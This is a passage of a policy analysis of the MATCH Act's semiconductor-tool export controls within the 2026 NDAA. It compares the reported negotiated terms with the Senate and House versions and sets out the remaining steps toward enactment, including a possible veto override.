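Congressional leaders have made the bills harder to veto by putting them in the NDAA, since Trump would have to reject the whole defence act. He vetoed the act for 2021 in December 2020, and Congress overrode him on 1 January, two days before its term ended. An override takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber. If as many House members voted as in July, an override would need 286 votes there, 70 more than the House's version of the act received. Many Democrats would have to support the final act,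 and the export controls might help to persuade them.

### The terms reported in December

According to Faisal, the negotiated MATCH Act would give allied governments 150 days to align their export controls and would let companies such as ASML service restricted tools in China only with US permission, whereas an earlier version would have banned that work outright. The table compares these terms with those of the two bills the negotiators were considering.

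| | Senate bill | House substitute | Reported in December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 240 days | 150 days |
| Longest waiver | 90 days | 60 days | Not reported |
| Servicing | Policy of denial | Licence required, with no clear standard of review | US permission required, standard not reported |
| Shipments of covered tools | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial | Restricted, standard not reported |

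The negotiators seem to have taken the deadline from the Senate bill and the treatment of servicing from the House substitute. The deadline is less certain, because news reports kept giving 150 days for the House bill after Baumgartner had changed it to 240, and reports of the deal could have made the same mistake. But it would be natural for a deal that began in the Senate to use the Senate's figure.

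If Trump signed the act on 18 December and the period ran from that day, the reported terms would give allies 150 days, until 17 May 2027. The House substitute would have given them until 15 August. At the 2024 rate of sales, Chinese companies would receive about 22 immersion scanners in the three months between those dates. Neither Japan nor the Netherlands has ever matched a US tool control within 150 days, so the shorter deadline makes it more likely that Washington would have to carry out its threat or grant a waiver.

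How much the change on servicing would help ASML depends on the standard of review, which the House substitute had also left unclear. A case-by-case standard would let the administration tighten or loosen the control as its relations with Beijing changed, the kind of discretion the sponsors set out to remove.

It is also unclear whether ASML would need American permission if the Dutch government had already adopted matching controls. This matters to the Dutch as much as the lost business. Their foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said in Beijing on 25 November that the Netherlands must make its own decisions on export controls, according to *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), a report by the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online. Requiring ASML to get permission from Washington would be milder than a ban, but it would not resolve the Dutch objection.

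The final text will also determine whether the measure covers every immersion scanner regardless of overlay, which CXMT, Hua Hong and Huawei factories it covers, whether it keeps the House substitute's protection for American toolmakers, and whether it expires after five years, as the first House bill would have.

### What remains before the bill is law

Bloomberg reported that congressional leaders could release the NDAA's text within days of Scott's approval. Until they do, they can still change the MATCH Act or take it out, as the negotiators did with the GAIN AI Act. After that:

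- The House and the Senate must each pass the same text. Members who dislike only the MATCH Act will probably have no chance to vote on it separately.
- The president must sign the act or let it become law without his signature. If he vetoes it, both chambers must override him.
- All of this has to happen before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Bills that have not become law by then lapse, and the sponsors would have to start again.

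In 2025 the House passed the final NDAA on 10 December and the Senate took it up a week later, so a similar timetable in 2026 would leave about two weeks to spare. If the package fails, the Senate Banking Committee may support the MATCH Act in the next Congress. Cramer has already referred to Warren as "Chairman," apparently expecting her to take over the committee from Scott in January.

Enactment would start the allies' deadline running but would not immediately stop any shipment to China.
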